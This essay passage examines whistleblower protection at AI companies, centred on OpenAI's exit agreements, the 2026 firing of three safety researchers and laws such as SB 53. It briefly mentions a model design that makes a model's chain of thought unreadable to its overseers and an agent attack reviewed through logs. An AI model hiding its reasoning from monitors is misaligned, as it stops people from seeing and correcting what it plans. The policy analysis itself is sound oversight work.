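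OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that authorized it. A signature doesn't prove he had read the clause, and companies in many industries ask departing employees not to disparage them. However, such an agreement is especially useful to a company with something to hide, because it silences people who know a lot and no longer depend on the company for a salary.

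In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali and colleagues), and that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared involved legal conduct. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

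OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate" and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company's own hotline is useful for reporting a dishonest tester, but employees who suspect the leadership need to report to someone the leadership doesn't control. Even an outside inquiry may not give them that option. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the lawyers who investigated Altman's removal in 2023.

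The request about public disclosure is harder for a company to grant, because each employee would decide when the other routes had failed and which secrets the public needed to know. An honest company could reasonably refuse it while accepting the other requests.

The letter drew attention from legislators. In *Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether the company followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, and California passed SB 53 in 2025. The exit agreements were the easiest part of the problem to fix because reporters could read them and everyone could see what they forbade, but it is much harder to tell why a company dismissed someone.

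Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

### The dismissals of October 2026

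On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers read these to see what a model is planning. A month after the report, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had been trying to keep such reasoning readable. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, has the fullest account.

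During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel and helped write a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared that proposal with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to talk to him. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him through OpenAI's internal system and the private messaging app Signal.

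After The Information's story, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. It suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models, and its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The team found that some of the researchers had set their messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, which commits companies to hiring outside evaluators.

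OpenAI gave no written reasons, according to the researchers. They describe what they heard as follows.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
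| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for written rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). They worried that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

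OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and agreed with the letter on outside evaluators and readable reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's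 access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with outside evaluators. Later in October, the company announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research. This is some evidence against that fear, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers by early December.

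The public facts fit several explanations. OpenAI may have strong evidence of a leak and good legal reasons for not publishing it. It may instead have made an honest mistake, because people who often talk to outside safety researchers are natural suspects when a safety-related secret gets out, whether or not they leaked it. Or executives may have used a minor breach as an excuse to remove critics, which would be bad faith. More than one of these explanations could be partly true, since the three people may not all have done the same thing.

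Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he could say so. This supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI later stopped tolerating it. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, but they would be just as useful to a leaker. If the researchers are innocent, the deleted messages may have been the best evidence of it.

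Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated uncritical employees who committed similar breaches. The dismissals would look more like ordinary enforcement if it had fired those employees too, and more like retaliation if it had only warned them. OpenAI has this information but hasn't made it public.

### When a warning is also a leak

A disclosure can both warn people about a danger and give away a trade secret. Suppose an engineer at Alder-3's company learns that the next model, Alder-4, will reason in a form that people can't read. Both outside safety researchers and competitors would want to know how the design works.

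OpenAI had good reasons to worry about leaks. Its security team found the hidden recorder in an executive conference room the same week as the dismissals. Employees had also complained for years that too many people could see the company's technical secrets, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI said it invests heavily in protecting against insiders and other attackers. If it had ignored unapproved contacts with outsiders, the same critics might have cited that as further proof of weak security.

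Phone inspections, message logs and bans on unapproved apps can identify an employee who contacts a regulator as easily as one who sells secrets. A dishonest executive can then call the warning a leak. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Grassley's office, describes claims that Meta maligned whistleblowers as "leakers" and fired two who had cooperated with the Senate. Grassley invited Meta to say whether it disagreed.

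Employees can abuse the system too. An engineer who has sold Alder-4's design to a rival could say he was warning the world about unreadable reasoning, and a poor performer could file a safety complaint the day before his manager fires him.

Investigators can learn something from what an employee disclosed and to whom, without guessing at motives. Sending a regulator the three pages needed to explain a danger is different from copying the entire design and sending it to an investor. This isn't conclusive, since a thief could also write to the regulator as cover. Even so, instead of trying to write a rule about sincerity, which wouldn't be useful, a company can write one about who may receive which information.

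### What the law protects

Federal whistleblower law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protection for private employees mostly depends on reporting particular kinds of illegal conduct. State laws are similar, though New York's is an exception. An AI company can do many dangerous things without breaking a law, so specific protection for its staff matters.

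| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | Lawful but dangerous conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Only if the danger is catastrophic |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Yes |
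| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Mostly no, but it covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose |

SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who can supervise the employee or investigate the problem. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A tester who saw her manager soften Alder-3's biology test would probably be protected, because assessing such risks is her job and biological weapons could easily do that much harm. A contractor who marked the answers would not be protected, and an employee outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general protection for people who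 report violations of the law.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it, and share the reports quarterly with their directors, except any director accused in a report.

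SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Employees who warn METR about a danger therefore depend mainly on the company's tolerance, unless a contract or another law protects them. The three OpenAI researchers also raised their concerns inside the company, and SB 53 might protect those internal warnings if the researchers reasonably believed that less readable models posed a catastrophic danger. A court would then have to decide whether raising them contributed to the dismissals.

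The federal bill would cover more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, and it was still pending on 5 November. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, praise its lower threshold. They note that the federal standard of a substantial and specific danger is decades old and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements that employees sign in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

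Grassley and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which almost always passes. On 4 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Congress expected to release the final bill within days, but it was unclear whether the amendment had survived. If neither version passes before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Another draft bill, described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, combines whistleblower protection with a three-year ban on state laws about model development. That bill could give employees federal protection but remove some of the state rules whose violation they might want to report.

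The EU directive's wording about the purpose of rules is unusually relevant to bad faith. A company that uses a model internally for months before testing it for public release may break no explicit rule, but an employee could argue that the company is defeating the purpose of the AI Act's duty to assess risks. It is uncertain how often courts will accept such arguments. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco who wrote to European regulators might have no protection against her American employer. It does protect public disclosure in some cases, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

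None of the three gives employees the financial rewards that seem to matter in health care. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same share of SB 53's $1 million maximum fine would be at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Larger rewards would encourage more reports, including more exaggerated ones.

### Channels, rules and reviews

An employee with evidence of bad faith needs to reach someone who can understand it, keep it secret and act on it. A regulator with technical staff and a duty of confidentiality is the obvious choice if the government is honest. Accredited external auditors could be a second route if the law also protected disclosures to them. A second route matters most when the company and the government want the same dangerous model.

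An evaluator who works in the company's offices is easy to reach, but colleagues may notice who goes to see her. She could avoid this by interviewing everyone on the relevant teams in private each quarter. If she talks to 40 people and publishes a damaging finding a month later, executives can't easily tell who helped her.

Employees may also worry that a manager will delete the evidence. A tester could guard against this by giving a regulator a cryptographic hash of Alder-3's raw results. If the file the company later produced did not match the hash, this would prove that it differed from hers, but not which file was genuine.

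Written rules on contact with evaluators would help both honest employees and honest companies. Korbak has asked companies for such rules. Anthropic announced in October that its staff should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except for certain categories, including model architectures. This is much clearer than leaving staff to guess, but the exception covers information that evaluators may need in a dispute about whether a model's reasoning is readable. As a compromise, companies could tell evaluators how much of a model's reasoning people can read and let one or two cleared specialists inspect its architecture on site.

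The rules should also name the approved apps and promise that nobody will lose their job for what they tell an evaluator within the permitted categories. But if the company can read every approved channel, employees will not use any of them to accuse their leaders. Somebody outside management should therefore hold the records, as with the logs of evaluators' own activity.

An independent review of dismissals would address the question about the three researchers that nobody outside OpenAI can answer. The review could start automatically whenever a company fires someone who has worked with evaluators or raised a written safety concern in the past year. The reviewer would see evidence from both sides, compare the case with how the company had treated similar breaches, and publish a conclusion that leaves out confidential information. A court can do some of this, but often years later and only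 if the employee can afford to sue.

The review would also be useful in less sympathetic cases. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. A reviewer would only have to decide whether the company would have fired someone else on the same evidence, not whether her objections were right. This test also makes it harder for a poor performer to save their job with a last-minute safety complaint.

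Management shouldn't choose the reviewer, just as a polluting plant shouldn't choose its auditor. The overseers of the company's mission could choose one, or a regulator could keep a list and assign someone from it at random. The reviewer would also need to see the messages at issue. A company that wants a fair review should provide a private channel that keeps records, and tell employees before a dispute begins that using disappearing messages could leave them unable to defend themselves.
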